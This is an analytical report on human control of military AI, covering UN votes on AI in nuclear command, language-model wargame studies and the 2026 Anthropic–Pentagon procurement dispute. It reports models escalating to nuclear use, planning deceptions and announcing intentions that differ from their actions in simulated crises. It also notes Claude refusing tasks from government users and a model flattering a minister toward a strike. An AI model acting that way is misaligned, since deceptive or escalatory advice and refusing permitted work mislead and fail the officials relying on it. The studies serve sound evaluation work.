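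The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The plenary adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. On the same day, the Assembly adopted the wider resolution on military AI with 167 votes in favour, including those of Britain and France.

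Britain, France and the United States gave one specific reason for voting against. In France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three, they said that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word, which also shows that the Trump administration still stood by it in October 2025. (RSIS writes that they meant benefits for nuclear command systems in particular, but the statement refers only to "artificial intelligence applications".)

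This reason is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other governments had the same complaint and didn't vote against the text. Australia wanted more in the text about the opportunities of AI but voted yes to send what it called a "demand signal" for human control of the decision, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Japan also wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, and it abstained, as it explained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

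The scope of the resolution probably mattered more. It calls for human control and oversight of every part of the command system and says governments should publish their policies, whereas the 2022 promise lets the three governments decide which actions are critical and keep the details secret. A message network that reroutes traffic automatically might be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the resolution. The resolution also came from the Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons, and the three governments have long resisted its attempts to set rules for their arsenals.

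Russia made this last objection openly. It argued that AI in nuclear command should be discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also called the resolution premature, because states share no definition of AI or human control and could therefore interpret any commitment differently.

Russia is right that the terms are undefined. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, similarly criticized the text for not addressing what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. But the lack of a definition is also a reason to work on one, which the resolution asks states to do. Russia's argument would be more convincing if Russia had proposed a definition.

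RSIS reports that China abstained, although its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the text ignored the nuclear risks of AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they disclose. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, noted that some countries that rely on allies' nuclear weapons also abstained or voted against the text.

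The sixth preambular paragraph had less support than the resolution as a whole. It expresses concern that "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" and biases in AI could produce misleading outputs, with outcomes as serious as the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". The plenary kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Switzerland abstained because it thought the paragraph mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might suggest that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. This criticism seems fair, because in most plausible accidents a person would still have to believe the error and act on it.

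The sponsors had softened the text to win over sceptics. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". But the softer wording may have won other votes. Switzerland said the changes had contributed to its yes vote.

### What happened in 2026

The resolution placed the subject on the agenda of the First Committee's 2026 session. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that the NPT Review Conference ended in May without consensus. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states therefore had no agreed conference document in which to repeat or widen their promises. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, described resolution 80/23 as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the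 divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Later in the year, at the first conference to review the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the 75 member states called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems, ETV Bharat's Telugu edition reported in December. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so none of the states making the call has such systems.

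ETV Bharat mentions a September 2026 proposal for a US-China alert system covering AI safety problems that could threaten national security. Such a system could help in a nuclear crisis. For example, if AI software at an American base sent out a false order to disperse bombers, a quick message could stop China from reading the movement as preparation for war. But the system would deal with failures only after they occur, and it would not extend the 2024 agreement to early warning or advice.

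All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have given money to the UN disarmament research institute's new centre on AI, peace and security, according to Geiss. Four of them had voted against resolution 80/23 and the fifth had abstained. They may find a research centre easier to accept because it makes no demands on them.

### AI advice on going to war

A nuclear crisis would probably begin with smaller decisions, and none of these nuclear promises covers them. Suppose soldiers from two nuclear-armed neighbours exchange fire at the border, and one government's ministers will meet in two hours. Their staff use a language model to summarise 400 reports, estimate whether the neighbour is about to invade, and rank five possible responses.

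The ministers remain free to choose, but the software has already influenced their choice. It selected which of the 400 reports to mention. Its estimate of an invasion also bears on whether using force would be legal, because the UN Charter allows a state to use force without Security Council approval only in self-defence. And if all five options involve some use of force, a minister who wants to wait has to argue for an option that isn't on the list.

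The General Assembly's general text on military AI includes safeguards for "the use of force" that could cover a decision to go to war, but it doesn't mention advice to political leaders.

Governments will also find it harder to test this kind of advice than targeting software. Planted errors work for testing long target lists, but they help little when a government may face a decision about war once in a decade. Nobody can be certain afterwards what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. An AI adviser could therefore be badly biased for years without anyone having enough cases to prove it.

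AI could also improve the advice. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons, partly because they relied on a single unreliable source. Software that traced each claim to its origin might have shown how many reports depended on that source. In the border crisis, ministers could ask a model to make the best case that the neighbour is bluffing, or to find a response that lets both sides back down. Australia and Switzerland said in their explanations of vote that AI might help reduce nuclear risks.

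### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave as national leaders in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of the same model led eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training) in a neutral situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and situation ten times.

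All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms even in the neutral situation. Nuclear attacks were rare. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic, and gave this reason for one nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though they showed early on that safety training affects how a model plays.

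In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated teams in the same crisis. The experts' and models' overall strategies were broadly similar, but their specific actions differed significantly. The models' choices also depended on whether they had to simulate a discussion first. The simulated players hardly disagreed in these discussions, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

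That last finding is a reason for caution about using a model to predict an opponent. If a staff officer asks the model to play a cautious general and then a reckless one, and it chooses the same moves for both, the exercise has revealed little about either general.

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each game two players led opposing nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

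At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). (Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces, while strategic weapons are aimed at an enemy's homeland.) A full strategic attack was much rarer but did occur. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although the rules allowed it. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

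Payne's models planned deceptions and reasoned about their own credibility, so they were much more capable players than those of 2024. Time limits also changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a known final turn. This matters when models give advice because real crises have many deadlines, such as an ultimatum or the minutes before a missile lands.

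Other researchers have asked models for recommendations, which is closer to what an adviser does. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, so a government could get different advice depending on which country it named in the question.

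*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) found that models gave inconsistent answers even when a question's phrasing changed but its meaning did not. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) found that simple steps by the user could greatly reduce escalation in a simulated crisis. This is encouraging, but it also means that a user could probably make a model more aggressive just as easily, perhaps without noticing.

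### What the games can and cannot show

Payne's 95% figure describes how the models played one game, not the chance that AI advice leads to nuclear war. Different rules could produce a very different figure. The models had a contest to win and nuclear weapons among their options, and their training texts contain a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction in which crises get worse. They may also have treated the situation as a game rather than a real crisis. With only 21 games between three models, even the figure for this game is uncertain. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%.

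Payne's study also had no human players for comparison, and people escalate in games too. In 1983 the American war game Proud Prophet, which involved senior officials, ended in a large nuclear exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken, who took part. Real leaders have been far more careful, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Models might likewise be far more careful in a real crisis than in a game, but nobody has evidence from a real crisis.

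The games are more informative when they compare behaviour under the same rules. If one model escalates more than another in the same scenario, or the same model escalates more when it has a deadline, the design of the game can't easily explain the difference. A defence ministry could use such tests to reject an unsuitable model, or to find out whether a model's advice changes with the phrasing of the question. Good results would be weaker evidence that a model is suitable, because one that shows restraint in 21 games may still act differently in a crisis unlike any of them.

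In all these studies, the models either made the decisions themselves or gave recommendations that nobody had to act on. None of the researchers measured how leaders decide after reading such advice, which is the larger gap. A leader might ignore an aggressive recommendation, or treat it as an objective analysis that supports what he already wanted to do. A model that tends to agree with its user could be dangerous even if it never escalated when making the decisions itself, since it might give a minister who favours a strike good arguments for one.

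Researchers could study this directly by giving experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, and varying whether the adviser leans towards force or restraint. If the officials' decisions followed the adviser's lean, governments would have good reason to care as much about "informing" the decision as about the decision itself. Such an experiment would share one weakness with the earlier games, because the officials would know that no lives were at stake.

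## Which uses the principle should bound

If a decision on war can depend on a summary that software wrote, a government that wants human-centred AI has to decide how far back from the final decision to require human judgement. It can't require it everywhere, because an army whose officers had to approve every spam filter and every order for tyres would have too few officers left to review targets.

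### Four tests

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons set the scope by function. People have to exercise control and judgement over any system that selects and engages targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and most campaigners for a treaty use the same test. It is fairly easy to apply, because an engineer can say what a system is built to do. But it covers an interceptor that fires at missiles over an empty sea and excludes software that gives an officer a list of 37,000 people to bomb.

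In its 2019 paper, the ICRC called for human judgement in any decision that could gravely affect someone's life. Death and detention clearly qualify. Many states would add escalation, since a clash between nuclear powers could affect millions of lives. Judging uses by their consequences is difficult because the consequences of software depend on what people do with its output. For example, a program that counts lorries at a border is harmless in itself, but a minister could take the count as proof of an invasion.

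Reversibility has less formal support. It would let software act alone if people can undo the result and have time to notice that it is wrong. Parts of this idea appear in existing texts. States that endorsed the Political Declaration promised to maintain the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. International law also lets a state respond to another state's violation with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. These should be reversible as far as possible.

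A test of legal duty requires a person to make the decision wherever a legal rule calls for an evaluation, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. This is the ICRC's main legal argument. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit, similarly suggests human oversight of targeting decisions and of assessments of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The test has a firm basis in treaties, but it doesn't apply where the law contains no rule.

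Russia, the clearest advocate of the status quo, thinks existing law is enough and each state should choose its own forms of control. The best argument for this is that armed forces operate in different conditions. A submarine crew without a radio link can't supervise software the way a headquarters can, and general rules such as proportionality already apply to systems not yet invented. But other states couldn't check control that each state defines for itself. Unlike the legal-duty test, this view also means a government could accept that proportionality applies to every strike and still claim that software can do the evaluation because an official approved its settings.

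### Six uses compared

The table shows whether each test would require a person's judgement in the individual case.

| Use | Function | Consequence | Reversibility | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against incoming missiles | Yes, it selects and engages | Yes, a wrong shot can kill an aircrew | Yes, nobody can undo a hit, but there is little time | Yes, though a commander can often judge before switching it on |
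| Automated cyber response | No for blocking traffic; arguably yes for attacking another computer | Depends on what the computer controls | No for blocking; yes for destroying data | No on the army's own network; yes for an attack or a countermeasure |
| Mass surveillance | No | Unclear, unless loss of privacy counts as grave | Partly, since staff can correct an entry but can't recall copied data | Sometimes, for example where a judge must issue a warrant |
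| Detention or watch lists | No | Yes for detention; often for watch lists | Partly, since a release doesn't give back lost months | Yes for detention; varies for watch lists |
| Intelligence summaries | No | Only if a grave decision relies on them | No, if readers have the originals and time to check | No for the summary; yes for an attack based on it |
| Logistics | No | Rarely | Usually no | Rarely |

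A government that thinks existing law is sufficient would look mainly at the last column, then decide for itself how its people meet the duty.

The tests agree most about logistics, but classifying a use as logistics can still mislead. GC REAIM is developing a classification that separates operational activities, such as fighting and intelligence, from administrative ones, such as logistics and training, to help governments set priorities. Treating logistics as administrative is sensible for spare parts, but not for software that decides which of two field hospitals gets the last units of blood. That decision could kill someone, and under the Geneva Conventions only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. Classifying uses by the decision involved would be better than classifying them by department.

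No rule requires a person to write intelligence summaries, and requiring an officer to approve each one would achieve little if the officer hadn't read the 400 reports it summarizes. Giving readers access to the original reports would probably achieve more.

The strangest results are for missile defence and mass surveillance. All four tests call for human judgement in missile defence, even though people have the least time for it there. None clearly calls for it in mass surveillance, one of the two uses over which Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

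### When a human step costs lives

Suppose eight missiles appear 30 kilometres from a warship, flying towards it at 300 metres per second, so that they will arrive in 100 seconds. If an officer must confirm each target and needs 15 seconds to do so, she can confirm only six before the missiles hit. Sailors would then die because of a rule meant to protect people, and the rule would have protected nobody, since the targets were missiles.

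The usual reply is that the officer can exercise her judgement earlier, by limiting where and for how long the system may fire automatically. This works well when she knows what is in the sky, but in 2003 a crew that didn't know shot down a British Tornado.

Whether a confirmation step saves lives overall depends largely on how many friendly flights there are for each enemy missile. Suppose that confirming each shot lets an extra one in 20 enemy missiles through, and that each of these kills ten people. The step then adds an average of 0.5 deaths per enemy missile. Suppose also that automatic fire would shoot down one in 10,000 friendly flights, each with two people aboard, and that an officer would prevent half of these mistakes. The step then saves an average of 0.0001 lives per friendly flight, so it saves lives overall only if there are more than 5,000 friendly flights for every enemy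 missile.

The 2003 campaign had nine missiles and some 41,000 flights, or about 4,600 flights per missile, so at these invented rates the two effects would almost cancel out. A ship alone at sea should clearly use the automatic mode under attack, but a battery beside a busy air base in a quiet week should not. Someone has to notice when the situation changes from one to the other, which is a good use of an officer's judgement.

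Speed matters even more in cyber defence. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. A duty officer who needed ten minutes to approve a response would have approved it after most of those computers were infected. On a hospital network, such a delay could lead to deaths.

But the case for speed is much stronger inside the army's own network than outside it. If software wrongly disconnects a supply office, staff can reconnect it within the hour. If it strikes back at the computer that sent the attack, it may hit a hijacked hospital server in a neutral country. Another government might also read an automatic intrusion into its military network as preparation for war. A reasonable rule would let software isolate computers and block attacks on its own, except on systems such as air traffic control, and require a person's approval before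 it damages anything that belongs to someone else. Defenders would lose little by this, because they can usually block an attack without destroying its source.

### Detention and surveillance

Outside weapons, detention is the clearest case for requiring a person's judgement. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern civilians only for "imperative reasons of security", and they have a right to appeal. A score produced by software isn't such a reason. Suppose a baker scores 87 out of 100 because he phoned three militants last month. An officer who questions him may learn that they ordered bread, but one who merely confirms the score will lock him up, and he may wait months for someone to hear his appeal.

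Watch lists can be worse than detention in one way, though they look milder, because people may not know they are on one. A woman on a secret list may know only that border guards always stop her, so she can't correct the mistake behind it. The harm is reversible in principle, but only if someone tells her about the listing or regularly rechecks the list. Notice and a right to challenge an entry probably protect people better than an extra signature when the entry is made.

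Mass surveillance is harder to fit into the principle, because requiring human involvement may not address what is wrong with it. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to assemble one person's purchases, movements and contacts into a file. Files on 100 million people would take 200 million hours, or a year's work for 100,000 analysts. Few governments could afford that, so the cost protected people regardless of the law. Software removes that cost, and putting an official in charge of the software doesn't restore the protection.

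People who object to such files object to their existence, even if careful officers were to compile every one by hand. Limits on what a government may collect, buy and combine would answer that objection. The protective meaning of "human-centred" supports such limits, but the command meaning doesn't, since a surveillance state can have a clear chain of command.

### What the Global Commission recommended

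GC REAIM doesn't choose a single test. It promotes "context-appropriate human judgement over specific uses, capabilities and decisions", which combines function, consequence and law without ranking them. Its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General came before its final report, which it planned for that September, and it described the contents as views and not yet as concrete proposals. They include the following:

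- States and companies should consider "human-centred safety-by-design principles", attack their own systems to find weaknesses throughout the life cycle, and keep clear chains of accountability.
- Developers should design systems so that an organisation can show who is responsible for what.
- Because autonomy reduces the human role at the moment of use, governments may have to secure responsibility through decisions made earlier in a system's life.
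- States could agree on ways to handle incidents between autonomous systems, and a committee could issue guidance on testing.

Its most demanding idea is that parties to a conflict should always be able to demonstrate that they have done "everything possible" to let their personnel apply the law when they rely on AI. Unlike most diplomatic wording, this puts the burden of proof on the parties rather than their critics. An army whose officers had 20 seconds per target would find it very hard to demonstrate this.

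GC REAIM's members agreed less about firm limits. "A number of" them regarded AI in nuclear command as a line states must not cross, which implies that others did not. The commission also called existing law "a solid foundation" and thought binding regimes difficult for a general-purpose technology. It warned against new terms that obscure existing duties, but "context-appropriate" could become one unless someone specifies what each context requires.

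### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

None of these tests specifies who should apply it. Governments usually assume that they will do so, but in 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over whether a supplier may also set limits on use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic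 gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

The company's chief executive gave a different reason for each. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that current AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work on their reliability. Better models could therefore remove this objection. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and better models would make that problem worse. He pointed out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

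Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The two sides probably meant different things by the same words. Parnell treated mass surveillance as already illegal, whereas Amodei was worried about the kinds that the law allows. Even launching the radar munition from the Geneva example would count as human involvement.

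The government's main objection was to the supplier's role. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also wrote that it had demanded "an approval role" in the chain of decisions. The court found that he was referring to a meeting in December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic said at that meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the worry is understandable, because a commander would not want to have to call a company during a battle. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the military and that his company had never objected to particular operations.

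### What the government did

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

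On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

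Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
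|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A procurement law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make a public example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential |
| Anthropic's influence on Claude | It can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery | It builds restrictions into the model during training |
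| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different laws. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its intentions didn't matter under the 2018 act (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the act did require malicious intent, according to a note by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The courts' statements about the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile.

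The appeals court and Judge Lin also weighed the evidence on reliability differently. The appeals court noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Judge Lin examined the incident the government kept citing, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. She also found that the military limits were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court's general point still has some force, because a model's training affects what it will do in an operation even if its maker never touches it again. But that is true of every supplier's model, and the Pentagon tests models before it deploys them.

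The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

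Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description of the terms doesn't match the two limits in the court record, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had allowed weapons development. Michael may have meant the older terms that Anthropic gave up during the talks.

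### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Under his January order, any company signing a new AI contract should expect to accept "any lawful use", a term based on the view that existing law is enough.

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, as reported, depends on law and department policy. If the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09, that limit could loosen too, while Anthropic's would stay the same. The two companies therefore differ more in who can change their limits than in what those limits forbid today. Amodei called the OpenAI arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked. He apologised for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

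### Should a supplier draw the line?

The best argument against supplier limits is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If each company set its own limits, an army's options would depend on which company won the contract. Speaking for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) stressed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

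In one recorded example, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation when talking to another contractor. Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection, but officials had already begun to doubt whether they could rely on the model.

A supplier does, however, know things about its product that a buyer doesn't. If a manufacturer says a parachute is unsafe above a certain weight, few people would accuse it of interfering in military operations. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of this kind. Its limit on surveillance was a political judgement, which a legislature would be better placed to make. But when the law is out of date, a company that declines to help doesn't stop the legislature from acting, and the government can buy from someone else. Judge Lin and Amodei both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

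The designation went further than choosing another supplier, and it may affect what other companies are willing to say. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes invites such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, raises the question of whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a risk too. If engineers learn that their company can lose its contracts over a warning, they will give armies fewer warnings.

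The limits suppliers set on how their AI is used are a weak protection, even where governments tolerate them. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to report a breach. A company can also change its terms when it needs money.

### UNIDIR's framework for industry

Common standards would make it harder to single out one company and would give armies fewer surprises. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, began work on such standards in October 2026. ETV Bharat reported that it was consulting defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors about "a framework for responsible industry behavior". The institute's director, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate within international law.

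The framework will consist of practical, voluntary guidelines based on international law and human rights. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Voluntary guidelines would not have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, and the reference to human rights may put off governments that don't accept that human rights law applies in war. The guidelines could still be useful if they addressed the main issues in the American dispute: which limits a supplier must disclose before a sale, who interprets those limits during an operation, and how a company can report that its product isn't fit for a task without losing the customer.
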